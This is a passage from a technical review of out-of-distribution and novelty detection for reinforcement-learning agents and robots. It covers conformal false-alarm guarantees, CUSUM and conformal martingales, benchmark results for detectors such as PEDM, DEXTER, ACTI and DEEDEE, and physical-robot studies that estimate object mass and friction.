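The limit is 25% with three known cases and 5% with 19. Requiring a minimum gap between clusters can only lower the rate.

GalilAI, however, violates the assumption by choosing known cases that are close to the test case. Suppose 60% of familiar blocks are nearly identical and each of the other 40% has its own small peculiarity, such as a waxed base or a chipped edge. Each peculiar block resembles the ordinary blocks more than any other peculiar block, so when it is the test case, its three nearest neighbours are all ordinary, and a precise enough search will separate it from them. The false-alarm rate is then at least 40%, well above the 25% limit for three exchangeable cases.

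The choice of neighbours can also lower the false-alarm rate, because the test case is less likely to be at the edge of the group if the known cases surround it evenly. *Conformal prediction with localization* (Guan, 2019) describes the same problem when calibration gives more weight to cases near the new one. In one of its examples, a threshold meant to allow 5% errors allows 9.5%, while another threshold allows fewer errors than intended.

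Guan restores the guarantee by considering the neighbourhood of every calibration case as well as the new one's. A similar repair for GalilAI would treat each known object in turn as the test case, with the new object among its possible neighbours. The robot would then rank the new object's separation from its neighbours against those of the known objects. With 30 known objects and 1,200 trials per search, this would take 37,200 trials, which is practical only in simulation. *Conditional Testing based on Localized Conformal p-values* (2024) instead centres the neighbourhood on a point drawn at random near the test case.

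### A guarantee about detection

Prashant and colleagues apply conformal calibration to a reinforcement-learning agent but claim to guarantee a minimum detection rate instead of a maximum false-alarm rate. Their detector contains five conditional variational autoencoders, which are networks that compress the next state and reconstruct it using the current state. A large reconstruction error suggests an unfamiliar transition.

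To calibrate the detector, the agent takes M steps in the training environment, each of which produces five reconstruction errors, for 5M in total. The detector sorts them from smallest to largest and uses the error at position δ × 5M as the threshold. It raises an alarm only if all five errors for a transition reach the threshold. Prashant and colleagues state that this rule guarantees a detection rate of 1 − δ per transition.

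The calibration errors all come from familiar transitions, so ranking them cannot by itself guarantee anything about unfamiliar ones. For δ = 5%, the threshold lies near the bottom of the familiar errors. If we also make the plausible assumption that unfamiliar errors exceed any given value at least as often as familiar errors do, a single network would detect about 95% or more of unfamiliar transitions. Because all five networks must agree, the guaranteed rate falls to about 75% even under this assumption.

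A threshold this low also causes many false alarms, since about 95% of familiar errors exceed it. If the five networks' errors were independent, all five would exceed the threshold on 77% of familiar steps. Prashant and colleagues acknowledge that guaranteeing a high detection rate leads to a high false-alarm rate, and they use several networks partly to reduce false alarms.

The calibration limits the false-alarm rate to roughly 1 − δ per transition if new familiar transitions are exchangeable with the calibration steps. A limit of 5% requires δ = 95%, but the claimed detection rate at that setting is also only 5%. Exchangeability is also doubtful because the calibration steps follow one another in the same episodes.

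The reported improvement of up to 17% comes from a separate comparison that does not test the guarantee. On LunarLander, a simulated landing task, the detector had an AUROC of 0.762 for changed transitions, compared with 0.648 for PEDM and 0.657 for another detector, DEXTER. The 17% is relative, and the absolute gain is about 0.11. The tests combined random disturbances of the actions with changes to physical properties such as gravity, mass and length. Changed properties alone are closer to an object with a hidden difference, and on these the detector came first in two of the four environments. In the other two, it scored 0.696 on a pendulum task, against 0.700 for PEDM, and 0.737 on cart-pole, against 0.750 for a detector based on uncertainty about Q-values.

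### One episode, many chances

If a detector has a false-alarm rate of 1% per time step and an episode has 500 independent steps, the probability of at least one false alarm in the episode is

1 − 0.99^500 = 99.3%

If steps were independent, keeping the false-alarm rate at 5% per episode would require a rate of about 0.01% per step. In practice, a small error in one step often persists into the next, so false alarms cluster in fewer episodes. If every false alarm lasted for a whole episode, a 1% rate per step would also be a 1% rate per episode. The rate per step is therefore a poor guide to how often the alarm will interrupt the robot's work.

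Engineers can avoid the problem by using the largest score in each familiar episode as a single calibration score. Nineteen episodes are then enough for a false-alarm rate of 5% per episode, regardless of how the steps within an episode depend on each other.

Even a modest rate per object can make most alarms false if unfamiliar objects are rare. Suppose 1 object in 100 is unfamiliar, the detection rate is 90% and the false-alarm rate is 5%. Among 1,000 objects:

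- 10 are unfamiliar, and 9 of them raise an alarm.
- 990 are familiar, and about 50 of them raise an alarm.

Only 9 of about 59 alarms, or 15%, are correct. At the same detection rate, half would be correct if the false-alarm rate fell to 0.9%, but a conformal guarantee of that rate requires at least 109 calibration objects. Thirty calibration objects can guarantee a rate no lower than 3.2%, at which about 22% of alarms would be correct.

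If the robot can examine a whole batch before anyone acts on the alarms, engineers can limit the share of false alarms directly. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values of m objects and finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest is at most kq/m. It then flags the k objects with the smallest p-values, and the expected share of false alarms among them is at most q. Bates and colleagues prove that this guarantee holds for conformal p-values even though they all depend on the same calibration set. But the procedure needs a lot of calibration data. Flagging exactly 10 objects out of 1,000 with q = 10% requires p-values of 0.001 or less, and therefore at least 999 calibration objects.

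### Adding up small differences

A small but persistent difference, such as the 1 cm by which a 0.52 kg block falls short, is easier to detect over several pushes than in one. The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, a method that the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, keeps a running total:

g_t = max(0, g_(t−1) + e_t − ν − k)

Here e_t is the latest error, ν is the average error under familiar conditions, and k is an allowance that stops ordinary variation from building up. The system raises an alarm when g exceeds a threshold h.

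In the following run, the robot pushes 0.5 kg blocks three times, then receives a batch of 0.52 kg blocks. Here e is how far each slide falls short of 12.7 cm, with ν = 0, k = 0.5 cm and h = 4 cm.

| Push | Shortfall (cm) | Running total (cm) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.7 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| 4 (first 0.52 kg block) | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| 6 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| 7 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
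| 8 | 1.4 | 2.9 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 3.3 |
| 10 | 1.3 | 4.1 (alarm) |

The alarm comes on the seventh push after the change, although no single shortfall exceeds the earlier threshold of 2 cm.

If the errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 cm, these settings give a false alarm about once in 340 pushes on average and detect a lasting 1 cm shortfall after about 8. A threshold applied to each push separately, with the same false alarm rate, would take about 25 pushes to detect that shortfall. Raising h to 5 cm reduces false alarms to about one in 940 pushes but increases the detection delay to about 10 pushes.

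These figures depend on the assumed bell curve. Conformal p-values avoid that assumption, but engineers cannot simply combine them with a standard method such as Fisher's test, because p-values from a shared calibration set are not independent. Bates and colleagues calculate that a nominal 5% false-alarm rate becomes 20.5% when there are three times as many test cases as calibration cases and large numbers of both.

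A conformal martingale solves this by ranking each new score among all the scores so far. If the cases are exchangeable and ties are broken at random, the resulting p-values are independent and evenly spread between 0 and 1. The method then works like a series of bets that the next p-value will be small. The capital starts at 1, and each p-value multiplies it by, for example, 0.5/√p, which averages exactly 1 for familiar cases. P-values of 0.01, 0.04 and 0.09 multiply the capital by 5, 2.5 and 1.67, bringing it to 20.8. If every case is familiar, the probability that the capital ever reaches 1/α is at most α. With the alarm threshold set at 20, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is therefore at most 5%, however long the robot runs.

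This strong guarantee can cause long delays, because the capital shrinks while nothing changes. With the bet above, it typically falls to about four billionths after 100 familiar pushes. Even if every later push had a p-value of 0.01, the alarm would need 14 of them to sound, compared with two if the capital were still 1.

The CUSUM version measures how much the capital has grown since its lowest point, and *Testing randomness* (2019) restarts it after every alarm. The related Shiryaev–Roberts procedure adds up the growth since each earlier push. Both raise an alarm when their value reaches a threshold γ, and both guarantee an average of at least γ observations before the first false alarm. This guarantee is weaker because false alarms will eventually occur, and one may come early.

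Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026), in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales*, show that these established versions can still be slow. The delay can grow in proportion to the time before the change for the basic martingale, and in proportion to √γ for the other two. Their own method starts a new series of bets at every observation and combines them all. For large γ, the version that controls the average time to a false alarm has a delay of about

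ln γ/D

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new distribution from the old one. They prove that no method can do better in the limit. For the 1 cm shortfall, D is 0.5, so a γ of 1,000 gives a delay of about 14 pushes. For the 0.707 kg block, D is 19.8, and the formula gives less than one push. In practice it would take longer, because the rank of a single score among 100 earlier ones shows only that it is the largest, not by how much.

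The theory assumes independent observations, so a robot should use one score per object or episode instead of one per time step. The robot also needs a long record of familiar cases before unfamiliar ones appear. If it handles a few familiar blocks and then only heavy ones, the heavy blocks soon make up most of the record, and a slide of 6.4 cm no longer ranks as unusual.

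## How well do general detectors for reinforcement-learning agents catch changed physics?

GalilAI searches for an action that exposes an unfamiliar object, whereas most detectors for reinforcement-learning agents score whatever trajectory the policy produces. The same detector has to detect noisy sensors, jammed motors and changes in gravity. Researchers have tested these general detectors much more widely than GalilAI. In simulation, the best ones catch large changes in physics fairly well, but they do little better than chance on small changes, and some flag changes very late.

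### Does a changed object count as out of distribution?

Nasvytis and colleagues credit Sedlmeier and colleagues with the first practical detector for reinforcement learning. The detector flags states with little training data, so it would miss a heavier block in a familiar position.

In 2021, Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro tested detectors by changing physical properties such as gravity in two simulated tasks and by corrupting the images in the video game Pong. The same year, Danesh and Fern's *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection* defined the problem as noticing a shift in a process's dynamics over time. Its tests included four sensor faults and four physical changes: wind from the left, wind from the right, altered gravity and a change to the agent's body.

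In 2023, Haider and colleagues added four simulated tasks and PEDM, the detector that takes the smallest error among many sampled predictions. They scaled the agent's actions, added noise or a constant offset to them, multiplied the masses of body parts, or applied an outside force. Nasvytis and colleagues report that PEDM tied with Danesh and Fern's detector on the earlier tests and clearly beat it on the new ones.

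| Work | What counts as out of distribution | Does a heavier block count? |
|---|---|---|
| Sedlmeier and colleagues | States with little training data | Not in a familiar position |
| Danesh and Fern | A shift in the dynamics | Yes |
| Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro | Changed physical properties or corrupted observations | Yes, but they tested only changes that made the policy fail |
| Haider and colleagues | Situations the agent has never seen and cannot handle | Only if the policy cannot cope with it |
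| Nasvytis and colleagues | Changed observations or a changed transition function | Yes, as a changed transition function |
| Prashant and colleagues | Unfamiliar states or changed transitions | Yes, as a changed transition |

Most of these definitions compare the test conditions with a single training environment, which suits the robot that trained only on 0.5 kg blocks. A robot that trained on blocks of 0.4 to 0.8 kg has no single set of normal physics to compare with, and the definitions don't specify whether a 0.707 kg block counts as a change.

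DEXTER, the detector from Nasvytis and colleagues, takes a short window of recent values for each quantity in the state and computes 794 statistics from it, such as the number of peaks and the correlation between successive values. An isolation forest then scores these statistics by splitting the data at random points and counting how many splits it takes to separate one case from the rest. Unusual cases take fewer splits. DEXTER averages the scores over all the quantities. It uses no forward model and ignores the agent's actions.

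Nasvytis and colleagues designed DEXTER for disturbances that persist from one step to the next. A smudge on a camera lens, for example, causes a run of similar errors. They imitated such faults with noise of the form

Y_t = φY_(t−1) + ε_t

where ε_t is a fresh random number at each step and φ sets how much of the last error carries over. With φ = 0.95, half of an error remains after about 14 steps. They criticised earlier tests for relying on independent noise or on constant changes such as altered gravity. For an unfamiliar object, though, a constant change is the realistic case, because a block's mass stays the same throughout the episode. DEXTER's success with drifting noise is therefore only indirect evidence that it would notice a heavy block.

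### Scores that rise in normal episodes

Researchers often test a detector by introducing a fault partway through an episode and comparing the detector's scores before and after. A detector can do well on this test without responding to the fault at all. Suppose a detector's prediction errors for a simulated spacecraft are around 1 during descent and around 2 once the legs touch the ground, as in every normal landing. If a researcher introduces a harmless fault just before touchdown, nearly all the later scores exceed the earlier ones, and the AUROC is close to 1.

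In *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag and colleagues avoid this with matched-time comparison. They run each episode twice from the same random seed, once with the fault and once without. They then compare the score at step 300 of the faulty run with the score at step 300 of the normal run, so any rise that happens in both runs cancels out.

The correction mattered most for a detector that measures how quickly trajectories with similar starting points move apart. Its average AUROC fell from 0.901 when Mittag and colleagues compared later steps with earlier ones to 0.539 when they matched the times. Even in fault-free episodes, it separated later steps from earlier ones with an AUROC of 0.812. PEDM's average fell less, from 0.935 to 0.874.

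Two runs matched by time can still differ in more than the fault itself. After a fault in the physics, the spacecraft may still be in the air at a step when it has already landed in the fault-free run. The comparison therefore includes the fault's indirect consequences, as Mittag and colleagues intended. It is only useful for testing detectors, because a robot at work has no matching fault-free run.

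### One spacecraft, nine faults

*OOD-RL-Bench* uses LunarLander, a simulated task in which the agent fires one of three engines, or none, to land a spacecraft. Mittag and colleagues trained one policy and fitted eight detectors to its normal episodes. They then tested the detectors on nine faults, with 20 episodes per fault. Each episode lasted up to 500 steps, and the fault began at step 166.

Five of the faults changed only the recorded observations. The other four acted during the flight: an engine command that stuck, a sudden change that multiplied every movement by a constant, the same change building up over 200 steps, and a version of that change that applied only when the agent fired the main engine. The table gives the detector with the highest AUROC for each fault. The false-alarm rate is the share of normal time steps that score above a threshold that catches 95% of faulty steps.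 The delay is based on the detector's own threshold, which was set in advance on normal data.

| Fault | Best detector | AUROC | False-alarm rate per step at 95% detection | Mean delay (steps, maximum 334) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy readings | Time-series features | 0.999 | 0% | 0.1 |
| Missing readings | Time-series features | 0.998 | 0% | 0.9 |
| Scrambled readings | Time-series features | 0.999 | 0% | 0 |
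| Shifted readings | State density | 0.997 | 0.6% | 0 |
| Delayed readings | PEDM | 0.697 | 85% | 323 |
| Stuck engine command | State density | 0.919 | 51% | 45 |
| Scaled movement | PEDM | 0.927 | 17% | 297 |
| Scaled movement, gradual | PEDM | 0.869 | 49% | 326 |
| Scaled movement, main engine only | PEDM | 0.636 | 88% | 334 |

The time-series detector summarises a window of recent steps by statistics such as averages and slopes. The density detector scores a state by how rarely similar states occurred in normal episodes. It did well on the stuck engine because the fault soon takes the spacecraft to strange positions and speeds, so the result does not show that it can identify an engine fault. It might likewise detect a heavy object only after the robot had dropped it.

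PEDM had the highest average AUROC over the nine faults, at 0.874, compared with 0.839 for the time-series detector and 0.720 for disagreement among forward models. PEDM averaged 0.81 on the three faults that changed how the spacecraft moved, which are the closest to a changed object.

#### Small changes

Mittag and colleagues also tested PEDM on scaled movement at five strengths. The simulator took each change in the state from one step to the next and multiplied it by a factor:

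| Factor | AUROC | False-alarm rate per step at 95% detection |
|---|---|---|
| 1.15 | 0.608 | 70% |
| 1.30 | 0.714 | 56% |
| 1.60 | 0.826 | 40% |
| 1.90 | 0.882 | 29% |
| 2.20 | 0.927 | 17% |

The figure of 0.927 thus comes from a test in which the spacecraft moves more than twice as far per step as it should. When movements are 15% too large, PEDM ranks a faulty step above a normal one only 61% of the time. However, these results are for single steps. A detector that combined many steps could do better, just as averaging over 16 pushes makes it possible to detect a block that is only slightly heavy.

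#### Late alarms

PEDM detected strongly scaled movement with an AUROC of 0.927, but its mean delay was 297 steps. The fault started at step 166, so the average alarm came around step 463 of 500. Over all nine faults, PEDM's mean delay was 272 of the 334 available steps, counting 334 whenever it raised no alarm. It never raised an alarm for the fault that depended on the main engine.

PEDM's alarm threshold is the highest score from held-out normal data. Faulty steps often scored above normal steps from the same point in the episode but did not exceed that maximum, so they did not trigger an alarm. For strongly scaled movement, the time-series detector had an AUROC of 0.899, slightly lower than PEDM's, but raised its alarm after 27 steps on average. A robot carrying an unexpectedly heavy box would benefit much more from the time-series detector, even though PEDM ranks the steps better.

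### A change that shows under only one action

The main-engine fault is the closest analogue in *OOD-RL-Bench* to an object that behaves normally when pushed and abnormally when lifted. PEDM's AUROC on this fault is only 0.636, perhaps partly because Mittag and colleagues label every step after the fault begins as faulty, including steps when the main engine is off and the spacecraft moves normally.

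Suppose the main engine fires in a share p of the steps. A detector that recognised all of those steps perfectly, and could only guess on the others, would have an AUROC of

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0.5 = 0.5 + p/2

If p were 27%, this perfect detector would score 0.635, almost the same as PEDM. Its false-alarm rate at 95% detection would be about 93%, because it would have to flag most of the steps in which nothing was wrong to reach 95%. These calculations ignore any lasting effect of the engine steps on the rest of the flight.

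So the low AUROC does not show that PEDM missed the change when the engine fired. There is stronger evidence that it did, because PEDM never raised an alarm, so even the steps when the engine fired never scored above its threshold. A lower threshold, applied only to those steps, might have caught some of them.

The same dilution would occur with a robot that handles a block for only part of an episode. If the robot touches the block in 10% of its steps and the block's weight affects only those steps, a detector that recognizes them perfectly would still have an AUROC of only 0.55 over the whole episode. Using one score per lift, or the largest score in the episode, would avoid this.

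### Six environments and ten policies each

Benchmark results from a single policy can depend on how that policy behaves. In *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility*, Mittag and colleagues repeated their tests with fifteen detectors in six environments, using ten separately trained policies in each. Besides LunarLander, they used Acrobot (a two-part pendulum that must swing itself upright), three simulated bodies that learn to walk or run, and a simplified version of the game Breakout. They chose the strength of each fault before running any detector, so they could not favour strengths that suited a particular method.

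In a comparison by its developers, the detector ACTI had the highest average AUROC, 0.958, compared with 0.917 for PEDM. Its lead was largest for the weakest faults, where ACTI scored 0.923 and PEDM 0.827. ACTI scored each step in 1.7 microseconds, about 130 times faster than PEDM.

These averages don't include changed physics. The main ranking uses only the four faults that met the study's requirements in all six environments: noisy readings, missing readings, shifted readings and stuck actuators. Scaled movement did not qualify for the three walking bodies because strong versions made the simulation numerically unstable. The version that depended on one action qualified in only two environments. In some of the others, the agent chose that action too rarely or too often.

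The results for changed physics therefore come from LunarLander, Acrobot and Breakout, and Mittag and colleagues report them separately. Each figure below is an average over five strengths and ten policies.

| Environment | Change in movement | PEDM | ACTI without actions | Time-series features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander | Sudden | 0.790 | 0.803 | 0.723 |
| LunarLander | Gradual | 0.729 | 0.720 | 0.657 |
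| Acrobot | Sudden | 0.948 | 0.936 | 0.621 |
| Acrobot | Gradual | 0.894 | 0.879 | 0.584 |
| Acrobot | Under one action | 0.622 | 0.622 | 0.490 |
| Breakout | Sudden | 0.727 | 0.890 | 0.917 |
| Breakout | Gradual | 0.667 | 0.809 | 0.847 |
| Breakout | Under one action | 0.600 | 0.897 | 0.586 |

PEDM's eight values average 0.75, well below its 0.917 in the main ranking. ACTI without actions falls from 0.949 to 0.82. No detector is best throughout. On Acrobot, where the state consists of angles and speeds, PEDM does far better than the time-series detector on sudden and gradual changes. The time-series detector does better on Breakout, though changed motion in a video game is weak evidence of how a detector would handle changes in mass or friction.

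PEDM's average of 0.790 for sudden changes on LunarLander also helps in interpreting the earlier 0.927. It is close to 0.791, the average of the five values in the single-policy strength test. The match is partly luck, because the two studies define their strengths differently, but it suggests that the policy in *OOD-RL-Bench* was not unusual.

#### Where ACTI's advantage comes from

Adding the action to ACTI raised its AUROC in the main ranking by only 0.010. The gain was no larger when the change in physics itself depended on the action, though one would expect it to be. In those cases, AUROC rose from 0.622 to 0.630 on Acrobot and fell from 0.897 to 0.894 on Breakout.

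ACTI's backward model did not help either. Removing it changed the AUROC by only 0.002, which was not statistically significant, and the alarms came about two steps sooner. Mittag and colleagues recommend the version without it.

Averaging the last 20 scores made a much bigger difference. At a medium fault strength, it raised ACTI's AUROC by 0.040 over scoring each step alone, but added about four steps of delay. PEDM, which scores each step alone, trails ACTI by 0.041 overall, so a moving average might bring it most of the way to ACTI's level. Combining scores from several steps makes good sense for a robot holding an object whose weight never changes.

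#### False detections in normal runs

Mittag and colleagues repeated the check for rising scores on all fifteen detectors. They took fault-free episodes, labelled the later part as faulty and computed the AUROC in the ordinary way, without matching times. Eight detectors, including PEDM and ACTI, produced significant detections even though there was no fault.

In an early trial that compared later steps with earlier ones for a single policy, including the action seemed to raise AUROC by 0.09, nine times the gain found with matched times and ten policies. Detectors can still pick up a real signal when such an artefact is present. Mittag and colleagues randomly swapped the labels of faulty and normal runs in blocks of 25 steps, and all fifteen detectors did significantly better with the true labels than with the swapped ones.

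The second study also set PEDM's threshold at the 95th percentile of normal scores instead of the maximum. PEDM's mean delay was then 12.5 steps, and ACTI's was 11.1. These delays are for sensor faults and stuck actuators, so they are not directly comparable with the 272 steps in the first study. They also come with false alarms on about 5% of normal steps, or about 50 in a normal 1,000-step episode. A detector that raised alarms at random on 5% of steps would, on average, raise its first about 20 steps after a fault began, so short delays at such a threshold are weaker evidence than they appear.

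### Two simple statistics

Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *DEEDEE*, asked whether a detector needs anything as elaborate as DEXTER's 794 statistics. DEEDEE computes only two for each quantity in the state, from a window of ten steps. One is the average. The other measures how similar the latest value is to the nine before it:

k = s · exp(−d/σ²)

Here d is the sum of the squared differences between the latest value and each earlier one, and s and σ are settings. The study set s to 1.5. If a quantity has hardly changed, d is close to zero and k is close to s. If it has changed a lot, k is close to zero. As in DEXTER, each quantity has its own isolation forest, which scores the two numbers. Fitting DEEDEE to 45 episodes took about 2 seconds, compared with 4 minutes for PEDM and 20 minutes for DEXTER.

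Part of the evaluation used the tasks and physical changes from Haider and colleagues. One of those tasks, Pusher, is nearer to the two blocks than anything in the two studies from 2026, because a simulated arm has to push an object to a target. Reacher involves only an arm that moves its fingertip to a target. These are the AUROC values for changed mass:

| Task | Change in mass | PEDM | DEXTER | DEEDEE |
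|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pusher | Minor | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Pusher | Severe | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| Reacher | Minor | 0.64 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Reacher | Severe | 0.56 | 0.88 | 0.72 |

Aljaafari and colleagues describe the change as one to the agent's body mass, so even the Pusher result is for a heavier arm, not a heavier object.

The results may also reflect how far the episode has progressed rather than the changed physics, because the study labels steps before the change as normal and later steps in the same episode as abnormal, without matching times. On Pusher, DEEDEE scores between 0.83 and 0.85 in nine of the ten conditions, whether the change affects the actions, the mass or the outside forces, and whether it is minor or severe. A detector that responded to the physics should score higher on severe changes. Its scores would be nearly constant if its output simply rose as the arm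 approached the object. The published figures cannot rule that out, but comparing changed and unchanged episodes at the same time step could.

The description of the data implies that the 45 episodes used to fit the detectors also contained the changes they were supposed to detect, whereas detectors of this kind normally learn from familiar data only. According to the text, DEEDEE also beat PEDM in all 12 tests with noisy observations, but the results list one test in which PEDM scored 0.87 and DEEDEE 0.82. DEEDEE is clearly fast and may work well for noise, but its results for changed mass are harder to trust.

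### From landing a spacecraft to lifting a box

Haider and colleagues' preference for prediction error over disagreement among models holds up in *OOD-RL-Bench*, which used matched times and different faults.

The AUROC values are much less likely to carry over to robots that manipulate objects, which neither of the 2026 studies includes. In LunarLander, the scaled physics affects the whole flight, so nearly every step provides some evidence. A robot reaching for a box gets no evidence about the box's weight until it makes contact. But it can then measure forces at its wrist, and a single lift may provide more evidence than hundreds of steps of flight.

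The two studies also come from the same three researchers and share much of their method, including the faults and PEDM as a main comparison, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

Most of these tests give the detector a short list of exact positions, angles and speeds, which a robot with a camera does not have. The robot could use a world model, a forward model that predicts how a scene will develop, often after compressing each image into a shorter list of numbers. The prediction error would then serve as a novelty score, as in PEDM. Breakout gives a rough idea of the difficulty. Mittag and colleagues compressed a stack of small images from the game into 128 numbers with a fixed random formula, and PEDM's AUROC in the main ranking fell to 0.805, its lowest in any of the six environments. A heavier block that stops 6 cm short may also change only a small part of the picture.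 If the world model makes larger errors about shadows or the robot's own arm, those errors can hide the one caused by the block.

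## What has been shown on physical robots?

Physical robots have recognised known objects by handling them, estimated mass and friction from brief contact, and raised alarms when a learned policy was failing. In these experiments, no agent trained by reinforcement learning used an object's response to decide that the object was unfamiliar. The experiments do show how much information real sensors provide about an object and how often thresholds give wrong results outside a simulator.

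### Recognition by sound and force

In *Interactive Object Recognition Using Proprioceptive and Auditory Feedback* (2011), Sinapov, Bergquist and colleagues had a humanoid robot lift, shake, drop, crush and push 50 household objects, including cups, bottles and toys. The robot used no camera, but recorded sound and the torques (turning forces) at the seven joints of one arm. It performed each action on each object ten times, producing 2,500 recordings. The researchers programmed all five actions in advance, so the robot learned to recognise objects but not how to act on them.

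The recognition program assigned the readings at each instant to one of 36 typical patterns, which turned every recording into a sequence of symbols. It used an alignment algorithm that biologists use for DNA and proteins to compare the sequences. Like dynamic time warping, this algorithm allows for differences in timing. The program then chose the most common object among the three most similar recordings, giving more weight to sound or torque, whichever had been more reliable for that action.

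| Action | Correct from both | Correct from joint torques | Correct from sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crush | 89% | 85% | 73% |
| Drop | 81% | 46% | 76% |
| Lift | 66% | 65% | 17% |
| Push | 65% | 15% | 64% |
| Shake | 29% | 15% | 27% |

Combining all five actions gave 98.2% accuracy, or about 9 mistakes in 500 attempts, compared with 2% for guessing. Two different actions improved accuracy more than the same action done twice. Similarly, lifting and pushing an object can separate the effects of mass and friction, which repeated pushes cannot do.

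The robot could not reject an unknown object, because the program always chose one of the 50 labels. A familiar bottle filled with sand would get the label of whichever known object it most resembled. The program could reject an object if its distance to the nearest recording exceeded a set maximum, but Sinapov and colleagues did not test this. They found that accuracy with a single action fell as the number of objects grew, because a larger set contains more objects with similar physical properties. A larger set would probably also make rejection harder, since an unfamiliar object would be more likely to resemble a known one.

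Later systems extended this approach to hidden contents. In *Deep Neural Object Analysis by Interactive Auditory Exploration with a Humanoid Robot* (2018), a robot shook identical-looking plastic capsules and learned to identify the material inside and its weight from the sound. In *Cross-Tool and Cross-Behavior Perceptual Knowledge Transfer for Grounded Object Recognition* (2023), a robot used six tools to stir, whisk or poke 15 materials, such as salt, water and glass beads, in 4,500 interactions. *ROMA* (2026) uses a large language model to interpret the sensor readings from six fixed interactions. To compare weights, the arm holds an object still for four seconds, raises it 5 cm and averages the force over the lift.

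Some home robots reject unknown objects by their appearance rather than by how they respond to actions. The *Hibikino-Musashi@Home 2022 Team Description Paper* (2022) describes a robot that labels an object unknown if the Mahalanobis distance between its image features and those of known objects is too large. It correctly rejected some unknown objects in competition. The robot in *Identifying the Unknown* (2026) learns what its table looks like without the objects it will have to recognise, so that anything new stands out. Neither method would distinguish two blocks that look alike.

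### Mass and friction from one push

*PhyPush* estimates an object's mass and friction but doesn't decide whether the object is familiar. The robot arm tries to push at a constant speed while the system records the hand's actual speed 100 times a second. Mass mainly affects this speed just after contact, while the object accelerates, and friction has the larger effect once the object slides steadily. A neural network estimates both properties from 60 consecutive speed measurements.

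The network trained entirely in simulation, on cubes of 0.2 to 2.0 kg with friction coefficients of 0.15 to 0.5. The researchers tested it on new pushes within these ranges, on cubes of up to 3.0 kg and on coefficients of up to 0.7. The errors below are for one version of the network, as fractions of a reference scale:

| Simulated test objects | Mass error | Friction error |
|---|---|---|
| Mass and friction within the training ranges | 0.024 | 0.054 |
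| Heavier than in training | 0.207 | 0.164 |
| Higher friction than in training | 0.034 | 0.168 |
| Both | 0.198 | 0.128 |

The mass error is nearly nine times as large for cubes heavier than those in training. A check of another version of the network against Newton's second law confirms the problem. For cubes within the training range, the estimated mass multiplied by the measured acceleration closely matched the true net force, with an R² of 0.97 (1 is a perfect match). For heavier cubes, R² was −2.97, far worse than always predicting the average force.

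The researchers then used the network on a real arm without retraining it, in 47 combinations of object, load and surface. Of these, 33 used a plastic cube like the simulated one, and 14 used a plastic container, a tin can or a wooden box. Versions trained with physical laws as constraints followed the true values more closely than one trained on data alone. But the published plots show averages of ten pushes, so they don't show how much single pushes vary, which would matter for an alarm based on one push.

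On the real cube, mass estimates tended to be too low and friction estimates too high. These errors partly cancel in predictions of steady sliding, but underestimating mass could make an unusually heavy object appear to be within the training range.

Light objects in a robot hand are hard to weigh with a sensor at the wrist. Sundaralingam and Hermans (2020), in *In-Hand Object-Dynamics Inference using Tactile Fingertips*, note that such a sensor measures the hand's weight as well as the object's. For a 1 kg hand holding a 50 g object, a sensor error of 2% of the total load is about 20 g, or 40% of the object's mass. Sundaralingam and Hermans instead measure forces at the fingertips.

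To estimate friction, one fingertip gradually presses less hard while the others hold the object, until the loosened fingertip slips. If the force just before the slip made an angle α with a line perpendicular to the surface, the friction coefficient is

μ = tan α

A slip at 22° therefore gives a friction coefficient of 0.40. The estimation method assumes a rigid object of known shape with no moving parts, so a half-full bottle would violate its assumptions. Sundaralingam and Hermans also estimate properties without testing whether the object is unfamiliar.

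### Two identical boxes on a real floor

*Nudge Before You Push* describes the closest physical counterpart to the two-block example. A four-legged robot with an arm patrols a building where boxes may block its path. It is allowed to push aside boxes of up to 3 kg but must detour around heavier ones or ask for help. The robot first nudges the box with a fingertip that contains an array of magnetic sensors. A typical nudge takes 2.6 seconds, including the approach and retreat.

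The study compared two ways of reading the nudge. A neural network trained in simulation estimates the box's mass. A simpler rule uses the rise in force:

s = highest force in the first second of the push − average force just before it

The robot averages s over two nudges and treats the box as heavy if the average exceeds a threshold of about 11 to 12 N, which the researchers set using boxes of known mass. The table shows results for 6 of the 12 combinations of container and load. The calibrated errors are the errors left after a simple correction fitted to known loads.

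| True mass (kg) | Average error (kg) | Calibrated error (kg) | Rise in force (N) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.69 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 5.3 |
| 2.46 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 6.9 |
| 3.19 | 1.27 | 0.69 | 13.5 |
| 4.65 | 1.92 | 1.25 | 16.1 |
| 7.42 | 4.88 | 4.23 | 12.4 |
| 10.52 | 7.23 | 6.45 | 22.3 |

Above about 4 kg, the estimates fell short of the true mass. The 10.52 kg box was typically estimated at about 4 kg, even after calibration. The rise in force still generally increased with mass, though not for every box. In tests on containers not used for calibration, the mass estimates wrongly allowed the robot to push heavy boxes in 20 of 39 cases, compared with 8 of 39 for the force rule. Comparing force responses directly was therefore more reliable here than estimating mass.

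If a robot had trained only on objects up to 3 kg, the force rule would work as an alarm for heavier ones. Counting each pair of nudges as one case, it caught 39 of 47 heavy cases (83%) and raised false alarms in 9 of 215 light ones (4%). But 196 of the light cases involved the same 1.69 kg cube. After allowing for the small number of containers, the researchers put the plausible share of missed heavy cases at 3% to 41%.

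The rule became much more cautious when the results of both nudges had to agree before the robot pushed a box, and it missed only 1 of the 47 heavy cases. However, the false-alarm rate would rise to 20% if the robot treated every disagreement as an alarm.

The robot also had to decide on the spot about two visually identical boxes it had never encountered, weighing 1.47 and 5.30 kg. It probed each box five times on carpet and five times on a plastic sheet. This test used a different force rule, based on the highest force without subtracting the force before the push. The robot was right in 15 of 20 cases. It correctly flagged the heavy box in 8 of 10 and wrongly flagged the light one in 3 of 10. With so few probes, the true false-alarm rate could be from about 7% to 65%.

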